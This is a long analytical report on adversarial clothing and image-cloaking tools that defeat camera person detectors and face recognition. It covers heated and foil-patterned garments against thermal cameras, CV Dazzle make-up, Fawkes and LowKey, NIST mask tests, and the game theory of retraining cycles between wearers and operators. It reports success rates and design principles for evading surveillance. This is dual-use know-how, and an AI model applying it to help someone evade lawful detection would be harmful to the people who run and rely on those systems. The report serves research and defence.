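| No optimisation over whole walks | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

Each version had 48 clips, so the last column corresponds to 19, 6, 2 and 1 clips. These numbers are small, but optimising over whole walks affected complete clips far more than single frames. The hat also helped a lot, probably because the head is a strong clue that a person is present.

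The camera was 2.5 to 3 metres up, a realistic height, and filmed the wearer from 12 directions, indoors and outdoors. The confidence threshold was low, at 0.3, which makes hiding harder. But the results don't cover ordinary clothes, so it isn't clear how many people the detector would have missed from that height anyway.

The real clothes also transferred fairly well to other detectors. YOLOv8 missed the wearer in 84.1% of frames and a transformer-based detector in 62.8%, although the search had used only YOLOv3. None of the five detectors in this test had been adversarially trained, so the test covered an operator who combines more frames but not one who also hardens the model.

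### Heat instead of colour

Surveillance operators can also gain by adding a thermal camera, without retraining the existing detector. Unlike an ordinary camera, which records reflected light, a thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdvDyn*. The amount depends on a surface's temperature and its emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates compared with a perfect radiator at the same temperature.

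Red and blue ink on the same shirt have nearly the same temperature and emissivity, so a print that is conspicuous in daylight nearly disappears in a thermal image, while the warm body remains visible. To create a thermal pattern, a designer has to heat parts of the cloth, insulate them from the body, or cover them with a material such as aluminium, which radiates weakly and so looks cold.

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt but, when heated, shows a pattern to both visible-light and thermal cameras. Black dye covers a printed pattern, and heating pads about a millimetre thick sit beneath the print, powered by a power bank. When the pads warm the cloth to about 30°C, the dye turns transparent and reveals the print, while the shape of the pads forms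 a second pattern in the thermal image. The print takes up to 50 seconds to appear fully.

Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings. They filmed the shirt in a room, a lift, a shopping centre and a street, but they show only example images from these tests and give no count of hits and misses. In their digital tests, the success rate was between 38% and 54% on pedestrian photographs from ordinary cameras, depending on the detector, compared with 80% to 89% on a set of thermal images. The 80% figure is therefore plausible for the thermal camera but needs better evidence for the visible-light one.

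The shirt also has practical limits. Long and colleagues found that it worked within 35 degrees of straight ahead and, for the visible-light camera, up to 30 metres away. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 60 metres in 50 seconds, so the wearer has to know where the camera is well in advance. On a hot day, the dye would probably clear by itself. Heated devices also need power and careful control, which *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes as an obstacle to long-term use. Chen and colleagues say that spreading heat blurs the edges of the pattern.

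### Clothes that need no battery

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* uses no heating. It divides a shirt and trousers into 25 mm squares, and a program assigns each square either printed colour or aluminium film. Five volunteers tested the clothes indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

The result depends partly on how the operator combines the output of the two cameras. Some systems merge the images before detection, some merge the features the network extracts from each, and some merge the final bounding boxes. Others run two separate detectors.

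| Detector | Misses in ordinary clothes | Misses in film-and-print clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged images | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Merged inside the network | 19.6% | 76.5% |
| Merged boxes | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible camera alone | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera alone | 11.6% | 64.4% |

If either of the two separate detectors can raise the alarm, the wearer has to evade both in the same frame. Based on the two rates, this could happen in 26% to 61% of frames, or in 39% if the detectors' misses were independent.

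Separate detectors had an even clearer advantage in digital tests of transfer. Clothes computed against one of the merged systems hid the figure from that system almost every time, but got past the separate pair in 1% of images or fewer. When the designers included all four arrangements in the search, the success rate against the separate pair rose to 96%. An operator therefore gains much more from an arrangement the designer didn't expect than from one the designer planned for.

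Clothes that target only the thermal camera can look ordinary. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, on the inside of the clothing. A thermal version of YOLOv9 missed the wearer in 80% of cases indoors and 77% outdoors, compared with 27% and 23% when they placed the squares at random. An ordinary camera would still find the wearer, however, and Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign, so the mismatch could give the wearer away.

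The AdvDyn project, which has military aims, is more relevant to retraining because its pattern can change after manufacture. Its patch has 24 cells, and a small voltage changes each cell's emissivity. Against YOLOv5, the patch had a success rate of 82% in open country and 56% in a city, using a pattern designed for each setting. With the patterns swapped, the rates fell to 69% and 42%. The paper's figure of up to 91.55% for switching patterns doesn't match the device's results. Rates that high came from fixed patches of foil and tape.

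Chen and colleagues switch the patch's pattern to suit the background, but in principle a wearer could also load a new pattern after the operator updates the detector. The wearer would then not have to buy a new garment for each update, though this applies only to thermal cameras. The patch has 24 cells that are either on or off, which allows about 16.8 million patterns. Nobody seems to have tested such a patch against a retrained detector.

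### Gait, body shape and clothes

A system can also recognise people by how they walk. Gait recognition typically extracts a person's outline from each frame and compares how that outline changes over a stride. A printed pattern doesn't alter the wearer's stride or build, so it offers little protection once the system has a clean outline. But a stride takes about a second, so if the detector finds the wearer only in scattered frames, the system may have too few outlines to compare.

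Matching by clothing needs much less footage, because one good frame can show the colours and cut of an outfit, and a rare pattern makes the match easier. Changing clothes defeats this match, but not one based on gait or build. None of the clothing experiments described so far measured whether a wearer who evades the person detector also evades gait or body-shape matching, so the size of the operator's gain here is unknown.

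### A person at the screen

None of these patterns stops a guard from seeing a person. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the most effective patterns tend to have saturated colours and strong contrast, which attract attention. Their own shirt avoids this until the wearer switches it on. Zhou and colleagues chose garments with busy designs that would still look plausible after the program altered them. People who rated pictures of AdvCaT thought it looked fairly natural.

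Ratings of pictures don't show whether a guard would notice the wearer in a crowd on a small screen. A guard with dozens of screens may look at one only when the software raises an alarm, so a pattern that fools the software still helps the wearer. If a guard watches one entrance continuously, the wearer would do better in a plain coat.

### What installed systems use

There is little evidence that operators already combine these signals. Dela Cruz et al. and Long et al. both describe pairing visible and thermal cameras as common, but neither group counts installations. Long et al. also list gait among the data used to train such systems, but name no site that uses it for recognition.

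Cameras that record both visible and thermal images are on sale, and Long and colleagues filmed their tests with one made for drones. But a system that has both sensors doesn't necessarily have software that combines their images. Many ordinary security cameras with "night vision" light the scene with near-infrared lamps and record the reflection, so they don't measure body heat.

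## Retraining in face recognition: masks, face paint and altered photographs

Laboratory tests of adversarial clothing rarely go beyond one or two rounds of redesign and retraining. Suppliers of face recognition, by contrast, have encountered a series of obstacles since 2010, including make-up meant to block face detection, photographs that people altered before posting them and, in 2020, millions of people in masks.

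### Masks before and after March 2020

When masks became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST tested how well existing face-recognition software worked on masked faces. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) covers 89 algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Each algorithm compared two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person. One was a good photograph from an application for immigration benefits, and the other was a webcam picture from a US border crossing, on which a program had drawn a mask. The test used 6.2 million images of a million people.

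An algorithm of this kind gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and accepts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the algorithm accepted at most one in 100,000 pairs showing different people, and then counted how many pairs showing the same person it rejected.

The best algorithms rejected 0.3% of genuine pairs (two photos of the same person) without masks and about 5% with the largest mask, which covered around 70% of the face. Some other algorithms rejected fewer than 1% without masks but between 20% and 50% with them.

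Four months later, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 algorithms submitted since mid-March. The median error with masks was about 25% lower than before the pandemic, and some developers had cut theirs by up to a factor of ten. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a set of conference slides from October, shows an error rate of 43% for a developer's algorithm from before March 2020 and 5% for one from July.

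In March 2025, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page still presented the November report as the current mask study. But NIST had kept testing new algorithms. *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, from the supplier Neurotechnology, gives results from December 2023, after 263 submissions.

| | Before mid-March 2020 | Mid-March to November 2020 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best error rates without masks | 0.3% | 0.3–0.5% | 0.13% |
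| Best error rates with masks | about 5% | 2.4–5% | 0.60% |
| Algorithms good with bare faces but weak with masks | 20–50% | 10–40% | not stated |
| Impostors accepted | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 2023 figures are better than they look, because the threshold accepted only a tenth as many impostors. However, the tests may not have used the same mix of mask sizes, and Neurotechnology, which came third, was advertising its own result.

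### How much of this was retraining?

The best algorithms hardly improved in 2020. With the largest mask, the lowest error rate was still about 5% in November, and a few pre-pandemic algorithms remained among the most accurate. One of them had rejected only 2.4% of faces in a medium-sized mask. Most of the quick gains came from developers whose earlier algorithms had been much less accurate.

Face recognition was also improving for other reasons. Brendan Klare of the supplier Rank One claims in *The Pros and Cons of Face Recognition* (2022) that errors across the industry fell about 50-fold in five years. At a steady pace, they would halve about every 11 months. General progress could therefore explain a 25% drop in the median even if no one had trained on masks.

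It can't easily explain a fall from 43% to 5%, which would take almost three years at that pace. Developers didn't tell NIST which algorithms they had designed with masks in mind, but Ngan and colleagues also see the largest improvements as evidence that some had adapted. In one approach they sketch, the software first checks both photographs for a mask. If it finds one in either, it compares only the area around the eyes. Otherwise it compares the whole face.

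The adaptation could bring new errors. When both photographs showed masks, most algorithms accepted 10 to 100 times as many impostors as usual at the same threshold. Only two developers, Idemia and Pensees, kept the rate of accepted impostors roughly constant.

NIST's masks were drawings in a single colour, fitted exactly to each face. Real masks, which the US Department of Homeland Security tested on volunteers in a mock airport, were harder. In 2020 the median system succeeded about 77% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*. A year later, with 601 volunteers, the average was 86% with masks and 95% without, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022). A median and an average aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy with masks probably did improve. Three quarters of all errors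 in 2021 arose while the system was taking the photograph, so retraining the part that compares faces would not fix them.

### An obstacle that doesn't respond

A mask hides information, but nobody redesigns it when the software improves, so the results show how fast suppliers can retrain against a fixed obstacle. At least one developer achieved a large improvement about four months after NIST's cut-off date in March, although it may have started work earlier.

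Retraining probably doesn't happen much faster than that. Masks were suddenly on millions of faces, which gave customers an urgent reason to demand better software, and a few hundred patterned hoodies don't create similar pressure. Training images were also easy to make. Ngan and colleagues drew masks on 5.2 million photographs with the help of a free program that locates the parts of a face, and any supplier could do the same.

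A designer of adversarial clothing can also respond. In four months, the designer could produce about 17 new patterns if each took ten searches and a week of computing, as estimated earlier. Each pattern would have to target a detector the designer could obtain and would need new cloth. Even so, the mask results can't show what happens when both sides keep adapting.

Patterned masks would have been a closer comparison with adversarial clothing, but Ngan and colleagues left them out, including those advertised as a defence against face recognition. They note that a pattern might make the software misjudge where the face is. Someone had also suggested to them that a person who always wore the same patterned mask would be easier to identify.

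### Face paint against one shared detector

Adam Harvey's CV Dazzle make-up and hair designs targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, which was unusually convenient to study because it came with OpenCV, a free library of vision software. Harvey could examine the same files that many operators used.

Viola-Jones moves a window across a greyscale image and puts each position through 20 to 25 stages of tests. A typical test compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, because eyes are usually darker than cheeks. If a window fails one stage, the detector drops it immediately. This saves time, but a face is detected only if it passes every stage.

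Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 22 independent stages and an ordinary face has a 99.5% chance of passing each one. It then has about a 90% chance of passing them all. If make-up lowers the chance to 30% at just two stages, the chance of passing all 22 falls to about 8%.

Harvey looked for the detector's weak points with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates, to generate the faces that the detector responded to most strongly. These faces showed that the detector relied heavily on dark areas around the eyes, a stable nose bridge, darkness under the nose and symmetry. Harvey then used hair and make-up to reverse or break up these features.

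Harvey tested the first five looks against three OpenCV files for detecting faces from the front and one for detecting faces in profile. The looks blocked detection in 19 of the 20 combinations, all except the first look against the profile file. He ran the tests himself on still photographs with passport-style lighting and poses. He warns that overhead light could change the outcome, and has published code so that others can repeat the test.

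Neural detectors removed this target by learning their own features from large numbers of photographs. These can include faces at odd angles, in poor light or partly behind hair, so reversing a few contrasts no longer reliably hides a face. Operators also stopped depending on one shared set of files. Harvey explains that breaking one Viola-Jones profile had meant breaking it everywhere, which isn't true of neural detectors. The old looks stopped working as a side effect of the move to neural detectors.

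Harvey doesn't conclude that camouflage is impossible. He calls CV Dazzle a technique rather than a fixed pattern, and in 2020 he presented two new looks meant to counter neural face recognition by disturbing the geometric relationships between parts of the face. His table of results covers only the first five looks, so it doesn't show how well the new ones work.

He has been more pessimistic about the contest as a whole. "Neural networks are anti-fragile. Attacking makes them stronger," he said in HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021). CV Dazzle is poor evidence for this, because the attack didn't strengthen Viola-Jones, which suppliers abandoned. The claim fits retraining better, though in the clothing experiments a newly computed outfit could still beat a retrained detector.

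### Changing the photographs a system learns from

A mask or face paint changes the picture the camera takes. Fawkes and LowKey instead alter the photographs that a face-recognition system later compares with that picture. They were designed for people who worry that a company will copy their photographs from the web to build a database of faces.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, start from a user's photograph x and a photograph z of someone whose face is very different. A feature extractor F turns each face into a list of numbers. The program then looks for a faint change δ to the user's photograph that solves

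minimise over δ: D(F(x + δ), F(z)), with visible change ≤ ρ

D is the distance between the two lists, and ρ is the limit on how much the picture may visibly change. The altered photograph looks almost the same to a friend, but a system that uses F or something similar gives it numbers close to those for the stranger's face. The user posts only altered photographs, so the system stores the wrong numbers under the user's name. When a street camera later photographs the user's real face, its numbers don't match the stored ones.

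In an invented example, the system represents a face as a single number instead of a long list. The user's real face gives 0, but the user's database entry comes from altered photographs and is stored at 8. Someone else is stored at 3. A new picture of the user gives 0.5, which is 7.5 away from the user's own entry and only 2.5 from the other person's, so the system identifies the user as the other person.

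Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the system had also learned from some unaltered photographs. It worked in all their tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) alters a photograph so that the numbers a feature extractor computes from it move away from those for the user's own face, instead of towards a chosen stranger's. It does this for several extractors at once, so that the change is more likely to work on others. In the paper's tests, the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's face recognition services fell below 1%.

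### Waiting for a better model

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach. Once a company has copied a photograph, the user can't alter that copy, but the company can keep changing its model. The protection lasts only if the original alteration works against every model that anyone later applies to the photograph.

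The researchers tested this with photographs of celebrities. They treated one person at a time as the user and altered only that person's photographs before adding them to the system. They then checked whether the system recognised new, unaltered photographs of that person.

In one set of experiments, the company knew nothing about Fawkes or LowKey and switched to newer feature extractors. These included MagFace, from 2021, and a model built on CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. Better models could undo the protection of photographs collected earlier. In the example with single numbers, a new extractor might place the altered photographs at 1 instead of 8. A new picture at 0.5 is then closest to the photographs stored under the right name, even though those photographs haven't changed.

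In the other set, the company adapted deliberately. Both tools were public, so it could run them on large numbers of other people's photographs and train its extractor to give the altered and original versions similar numbers. The resulting model largely resisted the changes. The company didn't need to know how the tools worked or have the original photographs of the people it wanted to recognise. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect altered pictures, which a company could use to identify whose photographs needed special treatment.

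Something similar seems to have happened in a commercial service. In January 2021, the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had changed its face-recognition model, and that their tests suggested it had learned to resist the released version of Fawkes. They didn't know whether this was deliberate. They responded with a stronger version, completing a cycle of attack, retraining and new attack within about half a year.

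The new version could protect photographs that people hadn't posted yet, but not the ones that companies had already copied. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore deny that users and companies are in an arms race. The new version might still raise a company's costs, and old photographs become less useful as faces age, though faces usually change more slowly than the software does.

### The same argument for recorded video

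In the same way, a wearer can't change a garment's pattern in footage that a camera has already stored. The operator can run every later model on that footage, and the garment has to defeat all of them to keep the wearer hidden.

In the 2025 tests, adversarial training of the detector cut one outfit's success rate from 96% to 5%. Someone who had worn that outfit in front of a recording camera might have gone undetected that day. If the operator later ran the retrained detector on the same video, it would find the wearer in nearly every frame. A new outfit computed to fool the retrained detector would not hide the wearer in the old recording.

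A newer model doesn't always detect the wearer. The original outfit was almost as effective against the FNC defence as against the ordinary detector. But the operator can try several models on a recording, and one success may be enough. The operator could also search the same video later for faces or compare gaits.

One developer's algorithm from before March 2020 rejected 43% of masked faces. By July, the developer had one that rejected 5%. Applied to the same stored photographs, the July version would match most of the faces the earlier one had rejected. By late 2023, the best algorithms rejected fewer than 1% of masked faces. The people in these photographs were mostly looking at the camera, so rejection rates would be higher for people walking past.

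Searching old footage again costs little if an investigator has a date and a place. If the system checks one frame a second and each takes 57 milliseconds, the time Zhang and colleagues measured for their blurring defence with a hardened detector, an hour of footage from one camera takes less than four minutes to process. That costs about six cents at the assumed $1 per card-hour. A month of footage from 200 cameras contains 518 million frames and would cost about $8,200, so an operator would need a good reason to search all of it again after each update.

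False matches limit large searches too. If a month of footage shows three million faces and the software wrongly matches one in 100,000 with a wanted person, the search returns 30 false matches. Running ten models and accepting a match from any of them could return up to 300. A guard or police officer has to check each one, so the operator can't keep adding models without creating more work.

### When the recording is gone

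Once footage is deleted, no later model can search it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) recommend that operators erase footage after a few days in most cases, and have stronger reasons the longer they keep it, especially beyond 72 hours. A supplier that needs four months to retrain a detector would miss that window, but a detector that already exists elsewhere could still be used in time. An operator who learns of an incident on the second day can also copy the footage before it is erased.

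What the operator stores matters as much as how long it is kept. Some systems, like the number-plate camera in the test with the wrapped car, save an image only when the detector finds something. If the pattern defeats that detector, the camera may save no image for better software to examine later. A system that deletes its video but keeps a list of detected people also has no record of anyone the detector missed. Against these systems, the wearer needs to beat only the detector running at the time.

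Continuous recording is therefore worse for the wearer, even if the live software is poor. A passer-by usually can't tell which kind of system a camera belongs to, or check whether the operator follows the deletion rule.

### When the picture is too poor

Later software can't recover details that the camera never recorded. Suppose a camera records a scene ten metres wide in an image 1,920 pixels wide. A person's eyes are about six centimetres apart, so they are about 12 pixels apart in the image. In NIST's border photographs, the eyes are 38 pixels apart on average, according to Neurotechnology. Even a very good face-recognition model might fail on this recording, and software that sharpens the picture can add plausible but false details.

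Poor image quality hides the wearer's identity much better than it hides their presence. In the same image, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 326 pixels high, which is enough for many person detectors. Blur and compression can also degrade the adversarial pattern, as distance did with the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues.

### When only the live alert matters

Some surveillance systems are useful only if they detect people immediately, so a later model can't make up for a missed detection. If an alarm at a warehouse fence should bring a guard before an intruder gets in, finding the intruder on the recording a month later doesn't undo the failure. Similarly, a system that counts people in a crowded station has to count them correctly while staff can still close an entrance. In such cases, the wearer only needs a pattern that works against the current detector for a few minutes.

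The intruder may still care about what happens afterwards, because the pattern delays discovery but leaves the recording intact. Once the owner discovers a theft, someone will probably watch that recording, and a person can notice a figure in a conspicuous hoodie without a retrained detector.

The live alert may matter least to a protester who fears being identified years later. An operator can search archived footage for that person after the software has improved, or after a new government has changed what it looks for. A garment tested only against the detectors of its own year can't protect against such a search. Covering the face and wearing plain, common clothes would leave less to find, although the recording would still show gait and build.

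## Who moves last, and how much it matters

When only the live alert counts, the result depends on whether the wearer's pattern or the operator's detector is newer. Game theory can quantify the advantage of being newer by listing each side's options and looking for each side's best choice, given that the opponent is choosing too.

### A spam filter and its opponent

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presents an early model of such a contest, drawn from spam filtering. A classifier plays against an adversary who disguises harmful messages as harmless ones. The model penalizes the adversary for every change to a message and the classifier for every feature it measures, much as an operator has to pay for a thermal camera.

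A spam filter might add up points for suspicious features and block an email that is 5 points over the limit. Misspelling "free" removes 3 points and costs the spammer 2 cents in lost sales. A friendly opening sentence removes 2 points and costs 1 cent. Deleting the link removes all 5 points but costs 10 cents. The cheapest way past the filter is to make the first two changes, and the spammer will do so if a delivered email is worth more than 3 cents. A filter designer who can predict this can prepare for the disguised email. In spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a filter that anticipated such changes could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

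Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues thought that finding one was generally hopeless because there are too many possible strategies. With just ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into spam and non-spam. They also objected that equilibrium strategies assume a perfect opponent, so they mostly studied a single move by each side.

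Their model also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and someone walking past an unfamiliar camera certainly doesn't.

### Three detectors and four outfits

The game has few enough options to solve by hand. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* provides suitable figures from its tests on real clothes. The table shows how often three versions of Faster R-CNN missed the wearer. "Trained" means adversarially trained, and FNC is the defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network.

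| Detector | Outfit for the ordinary detector | Outfit for the trained detector | Outfit for FNC | Outfit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Trained | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |

In a leader-follower game, one side commits to a choice and the other responds. If the operator leads by choosing a detector, the wearer picks the option with the highest success rate in that detector's row. The operator's best choice is then the trained detector, against which the wearer succeeds in 76.56% of frames.

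If the wearer moves first, the operator responds with the detector that has the lowest success rate in the outfit's column. A wearer who expects this chooses the outfit designed against all three detectors and still succeeds in 64.84% of frames. A wearer who expects no response might choose the outfit designed against the ordinary detector, which then succeeds in only 5.47% of frames.

Moving last therefore gains the wearer about 12 percentage points, while foreseeing the operator's response gains about 59. The percentages suggest that each figure comes from 128 frames, in which case the three results would be 98, 83 and 7 frames. In a test with two actors, chance could explain the difference of 15 frames but could hardly explain the difference of 76.

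The digital tests show the same pattern. The detector's average precision is 6% if the operator moves first, 11% if a wearer with foresight moves first, and 63% if the wearer moves first without expecting retraining.

If neither side knows the other's choice, each can choose at random in fixed proportions, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The operator does best by using the trained detector about 81% of the time and FNC the rest. The wearer does best by wearing the outfit for the trained detector 53% of the time and the outfit for all three 47%. The wearer then succeeds in about 71% of frames, and neither side can do better by changing only its own proportions.

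Dalvi and colleagues' objection matters here. Against someone in an outfit made for the ordinary detector, the operator's "best" mix misses the wearer in 22% of frames, while the trained detector alone misses the wearer in 5%. An operator who expects mostly these older outfits would do better with the trained detector alone.

These figures come from a very small game, in which all three detectors are versions of the same one and the designers had full access to them. The answer also depends on which options are included. The researchers made no outfit specifically against IDBD, a filter from the same tests. IDBD never missed the wearer in more than 69.53% of frames, which would make it look like a better first move than the trained detector, but an outfit designed against it might have evaded it much more often.

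### Does the cycle settle?

The same table shows what happens if each side keeps responding to the other's latest move:

1. The operator installs the trained detector, and the wearer switches to the outfit made for it, which succeeds in 76.56% of frames.
2. The operator switches to FNC, and the rate falls to 46.88%.
3. The wearer switches to the outfit for FNC, and the rate rises to 99.22%.
4. The operator goes back to the trained detector, and the rate falls to 7.81%.

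The wearer then returns to the outfit in step 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If all four situations last equally long, the wearer averages 58%. The outfit for all three detectors would have guaranteed at least 64.84% against any of them.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that retraining can cycle even when the classifier simply multiplies each clue by a weight and adds the results. For example, a weak clue might average +0.01 in images of people and −0.01 in other images, with an attacker able to shift it by 0.02. The classifier starts with a positive weight for this clue, so the attacker lowers its average in images of people to −0.01. Because that average is now negative, the retrained classifier gives the clue a negative weight. The attacker then raises the average to +0.03, which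 makes the next classifier's weight positive again.

This game has an equilibrium in which the attacker shifts the clue by only 0.01. The clue's average is then zero for every image, so it carries no information, and the classifier ignores it and relies on clues too strong for the attacker to reverse. Alternating retraining doesn't reach this equilibrium, because the strongest attack always overshoots zero and leaves a clue that the next classifier can use.

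Balcan and colleagues tested this with 2,000 weak clues and one strong clue that was right 70% of the time. After alternating training, the classifier was right in 100% of cases without an attack and 0% under attack. When they instead wrote the worst-case attack directly into the loss, it was right in about 70% of cases with or without an attack.

The failure depended on how thoroughly the classifier adapted to each attack. In a test on handwritten zeros and ones, one small adjustment of the weights per attack worked about as well as the direct method, but a second adjustment cut accuracy under attack by 10 points, and a third by almost 20. PBCAT is closer to the single-adjustment case because it changes the weights only slightly before it updates its patterns. A supplier who trains a detector thoroughly on this year's garments and then waits for next year's is closer to the cases where accuracy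 fell.

The proof assumes that the clues are independent within each class and that both sides find their best response every time. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that such equilibrium results rest on toy models. The results show that retraining can fail to settle, but a real detector might behave differently.

Still, Bayer and colleagues had a similar problem when they retrained YOLOv10, and they solved it by keeping the old patches in the training set. Game theorists have a related remedy called fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of all the opponent's past moves. In a game as small as the one in the table, each side's overall mix of moves then approaches its best mix.

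### Choosing a detector at random

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) give a different reason why the cycle might not settle. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, they prove that if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for changing images, no fixed classifier and fixed attack can be best responses to each other. Retraining protects the images that the attack reached by moving the boundary between two classes, but other images then lie close to the new boundary.

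Balcan and colleagues do find such a pair, because their attacker is not penalized for an unnecessary change. Clothing has features of both models. A patterned shirt appears in every frame whether or not the wearer needs it there, as in their model, but a bolder print may attract more attention, which would act as a penalty.

Pinot and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between two classifiers at random. In their illustration, an attacker can get eight points misclassified. Adversarial training prevents five attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. When a coin toss picks the classifier, two of the original attacks always work, while the other six and three new ones work half the time. On average, 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

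They prove that some mixture of this kind beats any single classifier, as long as the attacker doesn't randomise too. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, a mixture of two networks classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this kind of test used too weak an attack. The attack follows the average of the directions that would fool each network. Suppose a step north fools one network and a step east fools the other. A step of the same length to the north-east may fool neither, although a step north would succeed whenever the system picked the first network.

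Their own attack targets the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the average accuracy. It lowered the accuracy of one such pair from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% of a single adversarially trained network. The same reversal occurred with all five network designs they tried, so the operator would have done better to use the single network.

This undermines the training method but not the theorem, because the second network only approximated a best response. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both sides can randomise, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows when random choice helps.

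Random choice alone doesn't stop an attacker who plans for it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers considered an attack on a large number of these variations computationally impossible, but averaging over the variations defeated the defence. An ensemble attack could average over randomly chosen detectors in the same way.

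Choosing between detectors at random is more useful in video than these single-image results suggest. Suppose an outfit always fools one detector and never fools the other. If the system picks either detector with equal probability for each frame, the wearer has only about a 0.1% chance of staying hidden for ten frames. This advantage disappears if the outfit fools both detectors.

A simpler option, for an operator with enough computing power, is to run all the detectors on every frame and accept a detection from any of them. With the three detectors in the table, none of the four outfits could then succeed in more than 64.84% of frames. The operator would do at least as well as by moving last, without having to know which outfit the wearer had chosen. This takes up to three times the computing and produces the combined false alarms of all three detectors.

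A system that chooses at random may also give different answers for the same recording, which is awkward if the answers are to be used as evidence. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) suggests making several random draws in advance and always taking a majority vote among them. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks.

### Which side responds faster

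Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can write emails for that filter, so the filter leads. If its owner retrains it every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, because they have to predict what the retrained filter will do.

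Zrnic and colleagues prove that each of these situations converges to the corresponding leader-follower equilibrium under certain conditions. The two sides must adapt at sufficiently different speeds, and both must learn from their results. Wearers get little feedback from real cameras, so they may learn too slowly for the result to apply.

The four-step cycle in the table gives a rough idea of what speed is worth. Let *o* be the time the operator needs to respond to a new outfit, and *w* the time the wearer needs to respond to a new detector. While the operator is preparing a response, the wearer's success rate averages 88% (the mean of 76.56% and 99.22%). While the wearer is preparing one, it averages 27%. The overall average is

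(88*o* + 27*w*) / (*o* + *w*)

| Operator's response time | Wearer's response time | Wearer's average success |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks | 3 weeks | 79% |
| 17 weeks | 26 weeks | 51% |
| 1 week | 3 weeks | 42% |

The 17 weeks match the roughly four months that some face-recognition developers took to adapt to masks. The three weeks include one to compute a pattern and, as a guess, two to print, sew and deliver the garment. In the second row, the wearer also takes more than five months to find out that the detector has changed. In the third row, the operator notices the failure almost at once and runs the detector on a central server.

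Neither side has to keep responding to the other. The wearer does better by changing outfits than by wearing the one made for all three detectors only if the operator takes at least 1.6 times as long to respond as the wearer. If the operator takes more than about four times as long, the operator does better by keeping the trained detector, which limits the wearer to 76.56%.

Computing probably accounts for little of either side's delay. For each outfit in the table, the designers' program went through 376 background images 100 times, far fewer images than in the searches discussed earlier. The designers don't report how long the search took or how long the clothes took to make. Adversarial training of a detector takes about two days. The operator also has to notice the failures, test the new version and install it, which could take much longer.

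There seem to be no public figures on how often suppliers update the detectors in installed cameras, or how long old versions stay in use. The available evidence is indirect. Harvey's estimate of when security systems stopped using Viola-Jones suggests that the industry may take years to switch detectors.

The best outfit depends on how many cameras still run the ordinary detector instead of the trained one. If fewer than about 29% do, the outfit for the trained detector has the highest average success. Above that share, the outfit for all three does better.

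However, an average over cameras can mislead both sides. A protester who walks past ten cameras may gain little from fooling nine old ones if the tenth is up to date. A burglar needs only one badly protected entrance, so one old camera there can undo the benefit of updating all the others.
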